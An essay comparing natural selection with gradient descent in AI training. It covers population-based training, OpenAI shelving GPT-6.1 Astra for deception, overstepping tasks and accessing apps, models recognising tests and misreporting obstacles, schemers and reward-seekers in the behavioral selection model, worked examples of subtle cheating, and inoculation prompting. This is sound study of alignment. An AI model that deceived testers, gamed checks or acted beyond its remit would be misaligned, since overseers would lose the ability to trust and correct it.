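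It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation needs two sharply different groups of circuits with none in between, whereas a realistic task such as predicting text involves many circuits, including ones for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Forecasts that training will select one of several "cognitive patterns" in such a model rest on the assumption that the patterns are as separate as the frequencies on a clock, and nobody has yet isolated them as separate parts.

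## Populations of networks that learn and are also chosen among

Whole networks are much easier to tell apart and count than the circuits inside them. Engineers often train several networks with gradient descent, test them, and keep the best. The group therefore undergoes both of Lewontin's kinds of change: transformational, as each network learns, and variational, as engineers select among them. How much each kind contributes depends on the number of networks, how much they differ, and how long each trains between tests.

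### Copying the better networks

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights but not the training settings, such as the learning rate. To find good settings, engineers may train many networks side by side with different settings, or train one, look at the result and try again with new settings. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) combined these two approaches in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*.

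In population-based training, a group of networks starts with different random weights and different settings. Each trains by gradient descent for a while, and then the computer scores them all on the task. In one version, it overwrites every network in the bottom fifth with a copy of a network picked at random from the top fifth. It also multiplies each of the copy's settings by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, before training continues. At the end, the engineers keep the network with the highest score.

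The settings therefore vary blindly, as genes do, but the weights don't. A copy also starts with everything its original has learned, so population-based training combines selection with the inheritance of acquired traits, which Lamarck wrongly attributed to giraffes. Jaderberg and colleagues list several earlier such methods, some of which computer scientists already called Lamarckian in the 1990s.

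A toy example shows why inheriting acquired changes is useful. Two networks each have two parameters, which start at 0.9 and should both be 0. One network's loss ignores the second parameter and the other's ignores the first, so each can fix only half of the problem. If they train separately, each ends with one parameter still at 0.9 and scores about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. But if the weaker network copies the stronger one every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, the pair reaches the best possible score. Most of the benefit comes from the copying, because one network's progress becomes the other's starting point.

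### One step with both terms

The Price equation, which splits a change in a group's average into sorting and alteration, now has something to put in both terms. Take two versions of the earlier one-parameter network, whose loss is lowest at 5. One is at 2 and the other at 4, so their average is 3. The computer overwrites the first with a copy of the second. The networks have then left 0 and 2 copies, which makes their relative fitnesses 0 and 2, and the selection term is

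$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{0\times 2 + 2\times 4}{2} - 1\times 3 = 1$$

Next, both copies take a gradient step. The slope of the loss at 4 is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.25 each copy moves by 0.25. The network at 2 has left no copies and contributes nothing, so the transmission term is

$$\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z) = \frac{0 + 2\times 0.25}{2} = 0.25$$

The average rises from 3 to 4.25, with 1 from selection and 0.25 from transmission.

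Selection produced most of the improvement here only because the two networks started far apart. The copies are identical, so if they also had identical settings, there would be no difference to select on in the next round. Suppose instead that the computer changes their learning rates to 0.2 and 0.3. They move to 4.2 and 4.3, which still gives an average of 4.25. In the next round, replacing the lower one with a copy of the higher one adds only 0.05 to the average. If the computer then varies the learning rate of 0.3 in the same way, the next gradient step adds an average of 0.21.

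Selection may still matter more than the size of its own term indicates. Keeping the network with the higher learning rate made the next gradient step larger, and the equation counts that gain in the transmission term. This correctly records where the change happened, but selecting good settings can improve thousands of later steps in which no network is replaced.

### Scores, passengers and luck

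In their largest test on language, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 networks to translate English into German. Each network took 400,000 gradient steps and could copy a better network every 2,000 steps. They scored the networks by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human translation. Gradient descent can't normally optimize BLEU directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged. Selection needs only the score, so it can improve a population on a goal that the loss represents imperfectly.

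On the texts used for selection, the best network scored 24.23, compared with 23.71 for carefully hand-tuned settings. On other texts, it scored 22.65, compared with 22.30. About a third of the improvement did not carry over, as one would expect if some networks were selected partly because they suited the particular texts used for selection. But the difference is small, and it did not appear when the team trained networks to generate images. The team selected those networks by one measure of image quality and reported another, and both improved by about the same amount.

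Another experiment tested whether copying the weights or copying the settings mattered more. On four tasks in a simulated 3D world, with 20 networks each, ordinary random search for settings gave an average score of about 58. Copying only settings gave 43, copying only weights gave 55, and copying both gave 68. The combination probably works because good settings depend on the stage of training, so a learning rate that suits a half-trained network may be bad for one that has just started training.

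Copying a network also copies features that had no effect on its score. When Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for an image experiment and an Atari experiment, every final network in each tree descended from a single starting network. A useless quirk of that ancestor could have spread to the whole population if training didn't remove it. Lucky discoveries spread in the same way, so a game-playing network that stumbled on a good strategy soon had many copies.

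### GPT-6.1 Astra

Training a population of the largest models would be extremely expensive. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, to train that one model. Laboratories still choose among networks, but less mechanically. They compare training runs, save copies of the weights at various stages (checkpoints), test the promising ones, and retrain or drop those that fail.

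OpenAI made one of these decisions public on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the bar in question was safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

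Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had also been expected to improve a lot on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. A release decision applies to the whole network, so OpenAI could not release these abilities without the deception.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Press coverage doesn't make clear how this model is related to the one OpenAI shelved. The version numbers don't help much, since in October the company published safety results for another model in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Davis (2026), in a second-hand summary of The Wall Street Journal's report, mentions that OpenAI would use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model (the network before the later stages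 of training that shape its behaviour) for further research, which need not mean the next product.

OpenAI may have trained the 6.1 weights further, gone back to the same base model and repeated the later stages differently, or started from other weights. In Sober's classroom, further training would be like teaching a child who had failed the reading test for admission, while starting from other weights would be like admitting a different child. Suppose a model deceives its testers on 20% of tasks and its successor does so on 10%. The whole drop is transmission if the successor is the same network after retraining, and selection if it is a rival that was already at 10%.

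The test results would be the same whether a deceptive network was retrained or replaced by one trained from other weights, but the risks might differ. The retrained network could still contain whatever caused the deception, in a weaker or better hidden form. The replacement would have that fault only if its own training had also produced it. Someone who knows only that one model failed and a later one passed can't tell which risk applies.

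### Good behaviour and good test results

Some writers use the behavioral selection model to predict an AI's motives by considering what behaviour would cause a given motive to gain influence during training and keep it afterwards. The model includes developer iteration, in which developers look at evidence that the training procedure didn't use, such as results on separate tests, and decide whether to release, retrain or drop a network. These decisions can work against training. If a network earned its rewards by cheating, gradient descent will have strengthened the cheating, but developers who notice it can keep the network from being used.

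However, developers can only select on what they observe. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidate models always behave well, 40 deceive their testers, and 10 behave well only when they recognise a test. An otherwise perfect test removes the 40 and passes the other 60. The share of models that always behave well rises from 50% to 83%, and the share that behave well only when they recognise a test rises from 10% to 17%. The test can't distinguish these two groups, so the ratio between them stays at five to one and depends entirely on what training produced.

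Retraining can worsen the ratio of well-behaved models to misleading ones. Suppose the developers retrain the 40 failures until all of them pass, and half learn to behave well everywhere while the other half learn to behave well only on tests. Of the 100 models, 70 then always behave well and 30 do so only on tests. Gradient descent created 20 of those 30, and discarding the failures could not have created any. The real proportions are unknown, so the example shows only that retraining models that fail a test can have different side effects from discarding them.

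Proponents of the behavioral selection model worry that a model with a reason to want to be deployed would try to pass inspection. They also suspect that developers who repeatedly train against something close to their own tests will teach a model to recognise them, and think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. One remedy they discuss is a test that offers a model a believable chance of high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward should accept, but one that cares about being deployed might refuse to improve its chances of deployment, so the test would miss some of the models that developers most want to catch.

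Some evidence suggests that models increasingly recognise tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's safety report on the new models. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, although they more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the tests are becoming more misleading, and reads similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. That seems a reasonable worry, though recognising a test doesn't by itself show that a model would behave worse outside it. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much better the new model is than GPT-6.1 Astra.

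### Few candidates, many steps

In the translation experiment, each network took 2,000 gradient steps for every chance to copy another. Each act of selection can also determine less than a gradient step can. Picking one of 32 networks amounts to at most five yes-or-no choices, because $2^5 = 32$, and deciding whether to release or shelve a model is only one such choice. A single gradient step can change every weight in the network, each by a different amount.

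Choosing among more training runs brings diminishing returns. If the scores of similar runs follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so a hundred times as many runs gives only about twice the improvement. If the standard deviation is two percentage points, choosing the best of 10 gains about three points, whereas gradient descent has taken all of these networks from useless to competent.

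Three release decisions for Astra are public. OpenAI released 6, shelved 6.1 and released 6.2. There were probably more candidates, since OpenAI also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use it internally, and outsiders may never learn of the models that fail. But even a thousand checkpoints would be few compared with the hundreds of thousands of training steps used for one modest translation network in 2017. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so selection has less variation to act on.

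Selection among finished networks is therefore unlikely to explain a complicated skill or a detailed set of motives in a released model. But it can strongly affect whether the released model has a conspicuous trait that only some candidates have. For example, a single decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, despite all the gradient steps used to train it.

Tests have more influence when developers use the results to change the training. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and, among other measures, strengthened its alignment training. A change like this affects every later gradient step. It differs from mutation because people choose it in response to what went wrong. If all candidates from one training procedure share a flaw that the tests miss, choosing among them can't remove it, but changing the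 procedure might.

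## The argument from human evolution to trained AI

Developers can test how a model behaves now, but not how it would behave if it were far more capable and had options that no tester could offer it. To predict that, some people look to evolution, which produced human intelligence. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception. By analogy, training an AI towards a goal need not produce an AI that wants that goal.

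The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Part of their case uses evolution to explain why an AI's motives would differ from what its developers trained it for, so it draws on a variational process to predict the outcome of a mostly transformational one.

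### Squirrels and sweets

Yudkowsky had used the example long before the book. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, he imagines agents who care only about spreading their genes. Unlike humans, they would not bother with sex that involved birth control, and they would give up sweets if sweets made them less likely to have children.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains the difference with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the habit spread. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to have young in spring, but it would need to understand winter, food and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain capable of this, and mutation could produce a simple urge to hide nuts much more easily. Humans came to like sugar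 in a similar way. Sweet food was usually nutritious, so a taste for it worked in place of a desire to eat well until people learned to make sweets with little nutritional value.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that gradient descent also produces stand-ins. They say it works by "repeatedly amplifying traits that seem to be performing well". One of their examples is chatbots that flatter their users. Training often rewarded flattering answers, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which persists even when a user is losing touch with reality. The training data fitted "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" equally well.

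The argument has several premises, and not all of them need training to resemble natural selection.

| Premise | Does training have to be variational? |
|---|---|
| Evolution favoured reproduction, but humans mostly want other things | No, this is a fact about humans |
| Stand-ins were easier to reach than a desire to reproduce | No, but the usual explanation relies on mutation and genes |
| Stand-ins are also easier for gradient descent to reach | Yes, if that explanation is the only one; no, if any gradual improvement has the same effect |
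| Stand-ins and goals come apart when an agent gets new options | No |

Most of the dispute is therefore about gradient descent. The word "amplifying" wrongly implies that the trait already exists, but this alone doesn't weaken the argument, because gradient descent might also build stand-ins.

### Directed steps and joint changes

A breeder who wants dogs to stop attacking strangers has to wait for suitable variants to be born, whereas gradient descent moves directly towards better behaviour on the training examples. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* takes this as a reason for hope, which is justified when the fault raises the loss. But the direction comes from the loss, not from what the developers intended. If users rate flattering answers highly, gradient descent will reach flattery sooner than blind mutation would. Gradient descent fits a model to the training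 measure faster and more closely, but this brings the model's motives closer to the developers' goal only if the measure is good.

Gradient descent also changes all the weights at once. Natural selection mostly spreads mutations that are useful when they appear, though other mutations can spread by luck or because they are inherited along with useful ones. Some writers infer that training can build complicated mechanisms that evolution could not, because the parts don't each have to be useful on their own.

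That is only partly true. Suppose a mechanism has two parts, with strengths $a$ and $b$, and affects the output only through their product. The product should be 1, so the loss is $(ab-1)^2/2$. If both strengths are 0, changing either one alone does nothing, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent is stuck. If random starting values put both at 0.1, each slope is about −0.1, so gradient descent increases both strengths together. Gradient descent therefore still needs every part to help, but only by a tiny amount, and neither part has to spread through a population before the other can start.

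This makes a wider range of motives reachable. Complicated motives become easier to build, whether or not they match the developers' intentions. Neither side can use this to support its case without a further reason to expect one kind of motive more than the other.

### A genome and a set of weights

The human genome has about three billion DNA bases, enough to hold roughly 750 megabytes of information. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's supplement, natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. The genome also affects behaviour indirectly, by specifying how to grow a brain that then learns, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts a neural network's billions or trillions of weights.

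Critics think this makes the human case a poor guide. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), argued that modern AI systems will understand human values because training exposes them to those values directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution had a nearly impossible task, because genes alone would have had to specify a brain that would grow up to want something very abstract in any environment. The equivalent in AI would be to fix a network's goals through its architecture and training settings alone, which nobody is trying to do.

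Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and a few genes could not encode everything a person would need to know to fake friendship. It was simpler to make people who really were friendly. Gradient descent can give a model an enormous number of conversational patterns, so this simpler solution is less necessary. It could produce a model that says friendly things in every training situation without caring about anyone.

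Pope's argument is about whether a network has the right concept, while the reply is about whether that concept controls what the network does. The early squirrels needed the urge before they could understand its purpose, but a language model learns a great deal about helpfulness and honesty from ordinary text before its developers reward it for being helpful. One explanation of why stand-ins are easier therefore mostly doesn't apply to it. But *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* concedes that a model may understand its developers' intentions without adopting them. The flattering chatbots, for example, presumably had some grasp of the difference between helping people and pleasing them.

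Some of the disagreement is about which biological process corresponds to training. CuriousApe11 suggested in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) that evolution set the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, so gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes largely agreed, but noted that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give learning a smaller role, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that view. Evolution is a better comparison for training if genes fix most human motives than if people learn them from rewards.

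In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman reverses the pairing, comparing training to evolution and a single session with the finished model to a lifetime. Buckman acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since large models have more parameters than human DNA can hold and begin a session far more capable than a newborn baby. The comparison draws attention to what a model learns during use, but the weights are still not as indirect as a genome.

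### Generations that start afresh

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas a network's learning carries over from one training step to the next. Pope based two objections on this difference in 2023.

Pope argues that people today behave differently from ancient humans because they learned in a different environment. Each person is born with a brain that has yet to learn, and people today learn in the modern world from rewards such as the taste of ice cream. Evolution did not train them in the distant past and then move them into cities. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two networks trained by the same procedure on different data, so it is unsurprising if they want different things. The feared case in AI is a single network whose learned motives lead to bad behaviour in new situations, and on Pope's view contraception is not an example of that.

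This is a strong objection to the example, but it still leaves room for a mismatch in what gets rewarded. Evolution produced reward circuits that respond to sugar, and those circuits then teach people to like ice cream. Developers can also reward the wrong thing. But Pope points out that they have one advantage, because they can train against a bad habit once they notice it, whereas evolution couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed.

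Pope's other objection is that the sudden rise in human abilities had a cause specific to evolution. Some people argue that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time, and that an AI's abilities might make a similar jump and outgrow whatever had kept its motives in check. Pope reasoned that if a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. For most of history, nearly all of this learning was lost with each generation, and only slight changes in genes carried over. Culture then let people pass some of it on. Even if just one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate improvements about 100,000 times as fast as evolution did.

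These figures are rough guesses, but the argument needs only a very large ratio. Training has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, because each gradient step builds directly on the last. Developers often train new models from scratch, but they usually give each generation much more computation than the previous one, so reusing the old work would save relatively little. Pope accepted that progress could still speed up in other ways, such as through AI systems that help with AI research, as they now do. But the human case would not be evidence of how large or sudden that speed-up would be.

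Pope's explanation convincingly accounts for why the human jump was so abrupt, but it has little bearing on the argument about motives. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, points out in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the disaster story in the book doesn't involve a sudden jump. Bensinger compares gradual progress to giving a general one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but tests of the general's loyalty while a coup would fail may be poor evidence of what the general will do once a coup would succeed.

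### Dogs instead of humans

AI developers choose the data, the rewards and the tests, whereas evolution had no intentions. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares AI with dogs. Over some ten thousand years, people bred wolves into animals that suit human company. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face strongly raises their levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions were mostly bred for aggression.

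Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour around humans, so on this view, whether dogs maximise their genetic fitness is the wrong question. Similarly, the right question about a model is whether it behaves in the ways its training rewarded, not whether it pursues reward for its own sake in every possible situation.

The revision has limits, and the post states several of them. A superintelligent dog might replace us with owners who gave it more affection and longer walks, so even successful breeding might not produce an animal we could trust with great power. Breeding also relies on random variation and can't write a concept such as "what humans want from a companion" into a genome. The post counts both points as advantages of gradient descent over breeding. But it also mentions that training a network on one narrow kind of behaviour can change its character much more widely than one would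 expect in a human, and concludes that no analogy can replace studying trained networks.

A defender of the book answers the dog comparison with the example of tigers. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so a tiger's bright orange coat doesn't give it away to them. Selection acted on whether deer noticed the tiger, which left the coat free to be conspicuous to other animals. Developers might likewise shape the behaviour they test and leave something else free to vary. This happens in deliberate breeding too. Breeders of bulldogs and pugs got the faces they wanted, but the dogs also ended up with breathing problems.

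The tiger example shows that a test constrains only what it measures, but it can't show how freely the rest varies. The studies of guessed networks found that some networks that fit the same data are more likely to arise than others, and that simple solutions often have an advantage. The breeder comparison adds the purpose that evolution lacks, but it is still variational because it keeps the litters and the culling. It therefore fits developers choosing among finished models better than it fits the gradient steps that made them.

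### The same argument about one person

Defenders say that their argument never needed a population. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list many differences between natural selection and gradient descent, but write that both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Gradient steps are directed, so "blindly" must mean that the procedure improves behaviour locally, without taking into account later situations or what kind of motive produces the behaviour. Gradient descent is blind in that sense. The proof that natural selection follows a gradient under certain assumptions adds little to the argument, since the weakness the two processes share is a lack of foresight.

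Bensinger restates the argument without evolution. Optimising a mind for success tends to give it many internal drives that happen to balance when it is doing well in training. Present-day models show signs of such conflicting drives. When developers fix a fault, they often seem to suppress it without removing its cause, so a model that refuses a request in English may accept it in Portuguese. The last two points are claims about networks and do not depend on evolutionary theory.

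One can test the first point on a purely transformational process. Suppose parents praise a child for good marks because they hope the child will come to love learning. This is transformational because only one child is involved, each lesson builds on the last, and no rival dies. The child might come to love learning, crave praise, or fear failure, and any of these motives leads to homework while the parents are watching. When the child grows up and the praise stops, the motives can lead to very different lives.

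A small calculation shows that gradient descent can do the same. Let $h$ be how strongly a network responds to what would help a user, and $f$ how strongly it responds to what would please them. If the helpful answer and the pleasing answer are always the same in training, the network's output there depends only on $h+f$. Suppose the correct sum is 1 and the loss is $(h+f-1)^2/2$. The loss has the same slope in $h$ and $f$, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount. If both start at 0, both end at 0.5. If $h$ starts at 0 and $f$ at 0.6, $h$ ends at 0.2 and $f$ at 0.8. The loss ends at zero in both cases, but the network responds to what would please the user as strongly as to what would help them in the first case, and more strongly in the second.

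If developers add examples in which the helpful answer displeases the user, the response to those examples is $h-f$, which should again be 1. Only $h=1$ and $f=0$ satisfy both conditions, so training removes the unwanted motive. Real motives are not single numbers, and developers may not think of the right examples. But the calculation shows that a gap can arise without blind variation, a genome or generations, and how better data can close it.

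The restatement therefore keeps the claim that good behaviour in training doesn't determine the motive behind it. It loses the specific reasons evolution was so likely to produce stand-ins, which were that the urge had to come before the understanding and had to be encoded in a genome. It is also somewhat less pessimistic, because many children do end up valuing roughly what their parents hoped they would.

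That last point isn't a strong reason for optimism about AI. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one can't simply raise an AI like a child, because upbringing works through the particular brain that humans have. People may wince at someone else's stubbed toe because they use their own brain as a model of the other person's, and a network doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use this way. On the other hand, children have built-in rewards for some bad behaviour, such as the pleasure of humiliating a rival, and developers don't have to build those into an AI.

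### From a possible gap to a large one

Hardly anyone denies that a mind can want something other than what it was optimised for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this, and *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of the argument and has no objection to the weaker one. One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that an optimised mind must want whatever it was optimised for. Humans are a counterexample, and flattering chatbots are a less dramatic one.

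To say that a gap is likely, we need to know how often such processes produce one, and human evolution is a single case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that evolution would produce different values if it were rerun from the level of jellyfish. This supports their view that motives depend on details, but it also makes one outcome a weak guide to how a very different process will turn out.

People disagree about how far humans have departed from what evolution favoured. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as an enormous success by evolution's standard because there are so many of us. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one side objects that people plainly don't spread their genes as much as they could. The other side replies that in many species most individuals never reproduce, and that selection works through such failures. The answer also depends on what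 evolution is supposed to have favoured. If future people replaced DNA with some other carrier of inheritance, they would have failed by one description and succeeded by another, and a commenter on *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* doubts that either description is correct.

One problem with the argument is that fitness compares types within a population, while a motive belongs to an individual. Natural selection can favour a type even if most of its members have no offspring, so one childless person's behaviour doesn't measure the gap between what evolution selected for and what humans want. In training, the loss and the motives belong to the same network. The gap is therefore easier to define for a network than for a human, and its size in humans can't be used to estimate its size in AI.

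A small gap might still have large effects. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a slight difference between what people enjoyed and what kept them healthy became a big one once technology produced Oreos and Doritos. A more general reason, according to *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, is that the best options for a strong optimiser often lie at extremes, where similar goals diverge.

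Suppose an AI values each unit of help at 0.9 and each unit of approval at 0.1. One option gives 10 units of help and 1 of approval, worth 9.1. Another gives no help and 20 units of approval, worth 2, so the AI helps. If it later finds a way to manufacture 200 units of approval, that option is worth 20 and the AI stops helping, although its motives haven't changed. But if approval beyond 20 units is worth nothing to it, the new option is still worth 2, and the AI keeps helping.

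The danger of a small gap therefore depends on whether the stray motive has a limit and whether the AI gets options that easily satisfy it. We can't settle this for networks by looking at human evolution. People's appetite for food levels off, but their appetite for money or status may not.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the continued use of evolution here to estimating a particular war's casualties from the average war when there are reports from the front. That is a little unfair, because nobody has evidence about superintelligent AI yet, and Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about situations that no test can reproduce. But researchers can train networks to check the earlier steps of the argument, such as how often training produces a stand-in and whether better examples remove it.

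## Predicting a trained model's motives from what training rewards

Training can leave a chatbot with an urge to flatter when its developers wanted it to help, so it would be useful to predict which motives might replace the intended ones. In *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) propose a way to do this. They argue that a motive is likely to end up controlling an AI if it leads to behaviour that makes training strengthen that motive.

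On a rival view, training shapes an AI as a chisel shapes stone. The effect of each update depends on what earlier updates produced, so one can't infer the AI's motives from the rewards alone. The two views sometimes lead to opposite predictions.

### From rewards to motives

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. A robot might have one that makes it grab rubbish whenever it sees some nearby. The pattern's influence is how much the robot's actions would change without it. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the weights that made grabbing more likely, and the pattern gains influence.

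Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern that favours whichever actions the AI expects to bring about some result. The definition is broad enough to include a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code. They use it to describe how an AI responds to its inputs, and don't claim that anyone could find a separate part of the network that is the motive.

To forecast motives, they draw a graph of causes and effects. Suppose training rewards a coding agent for passing tests and for getting high scores from a second network that judges its answers. Arrows lead from the agent's actions to these two results, from the results to reward, and from reward to which patterns still have influence when people use the agent. For any candidate motive, they ask what an agent with that motive would do in training, then follow the arrows to see whether those actions would help the motive keep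 its influence.

For example, an agent might want a high number in the training log. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training favors this motive, because passing tests also raises the reward used in training. If the agent learns to edit the log directly, the number rises but the reward doesn't, so training doesn't favor the motive.

In this simple graph, three groups of motives do as well as possible:

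| Group | What the AI wants | Why training favours it | Likely behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or continued influence for its own sake | These are what keep a motive in place | Keeps following whatever brings reward or influence locally |
| Schemers | Something that needs influence later, such as long-term power | High reward now gets the AI into use | Tries to gain power |
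| Kludges | A mixture of narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge | Together the aims produce high reward on the training tasks | Depends on the mixture, and may be much the same as in training |

The motive that developers intend, such as following instructions, earns less reward than these whenever breaking an instruction is rewarded more than following it. Mallen later stressed in *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* that the best-adapted motives in all three groups produce the same behaviour in training, but could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. We therefore can't predict from the rewards which group to expect.

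Mallen and Shlegeris choose between the groups with what they call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from behaviour that makes a motive more or less likely. One important prior comes from the text a language model learns from before reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that this text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a helpful character could start out much more likely than a scheming one. Motives that are simple or need less reasoning may also be more likely. Counting the possible goals favours schemers only under assumptions like those that the experiments with guessed networks called into question.

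Suppose that before reinforcement learning an instruction-following motive is 100 times as likely as a reward-seeking one, and that training then favours reward-seeking by 20 to 1. Instruction-following is still 5 times as likely after training. This is Bayesian updating, which uses the same arithmetic as selection among candidates that are all present at the start. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that the comparison is inexact, since enough training overwhelms some priors but not others.

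The priors are also the method's weak point. They cover everything the graph leaves out, so one can explain almost any surprising motive afterwards by saying its prior must have been high. Mallen also concedes that the graph omits an AI's reflection on its own aims, which might be the main source of those aims.

### The hack that never came up again

The AI researcher Alex Turner developed the image of the chisel with Quintin Pope in 2022. In a comment on a later experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Turner describes reward as reinforcing the computations that led to it, and says that people had mostly thought of reinforcement learning "as a sieve". The sieve corresponds to the admission rule in Sober's classroom, and the chisel to the lessons.

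Mallen and Shlegeris give an example of how the lessons could matter. Early in training, an AI tries a way of cheating, gets caught a few times and loses reward. It stops cheating, so it never discovers a subtler version that would have earned more than honest work.

Some invented numbers show when this would happen. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, crude cheating earns 0 because the checks catch it, and subtle cheating earns 1 because the checks miss it. At first the agent cheats on 10% of tasks, and 1% of its cheating is subtle.

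Someone who thinks of these as three rival behaviours can apply the replicator equation. The average reward is 0.541, so the share of subtle cheating grows at a rate of 46%, and that of honest work at only 6%. Subtle cheating starts at one task in 1,000 but eventually takes over. The causal graph gives the same forecast, because a motive that produces subtle cheating earns the most reward.

But the network may make two decisions, first whether to cheat and then how. Cheating as a whole earns an average of 0.01, far below 0.6, so training makes it rarer. Training also makes the remaining cheats subtler, but only through the few tasks on which the agent happens to cheat subtly. If one logit controls each decision, the tendency to cheat initially falls about 54 times as fast as the tendency towards subtlety rises. By the time the agent cheats on one task in 10,000, it cheats subtly on only about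 one in a million, so it has in effect learned not to cheat.

Suppose the developers add the check for crude cheating late, when the agent already cheats on 99.9% of tasks. The agent then gets plenty of practice at cheating and almost none at honest work, so it learns to cheat subtly about 17 times as fast as it learns to stop cheating. Once the check is in place, the rewards are the same whether it began early or late, but the early check produces an honest agent and the late one a skilled cheat.

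Mallen and Shlegeris think this kind of path dependence is somewhat plausible. If motives form this way, they write, their model "isn't going to be very helpful at predicting AI motivations". They also think many current models finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that training would reward, which they count as an effect of the priors. That is a fair description of the first agent, but one could forecast it only by knowing that the network treats all cheating alike.

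### The same answers under a different prompt

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that when a model is trained on given answers, the prompts that come with those answers matter a great deal. The prompts shouldn't matter much under a cruder selection framing than Mallen and Shlegeris's, in which training favours whatever motives fit the answers.

In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to reproduce answers to school mathematics questions. All the answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to answer unrelated questions the same way. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to each prompt. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead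 suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

They used the same method against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models that learn to write insecure code may express hostility towards humans. When the training prompts described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant", it still learned to write insecure code, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A similar prompt that mentioned code but not its flaws did not have this effect.

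Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the training answers are to the model. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time. Training on a Spanish answer then raises the logit for Spanish at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, that factor is only 0.05, so training does less to change the model's tendency to speak Spanish. But some prompts could still bring out the wider misbehaviour in the inoculated models.

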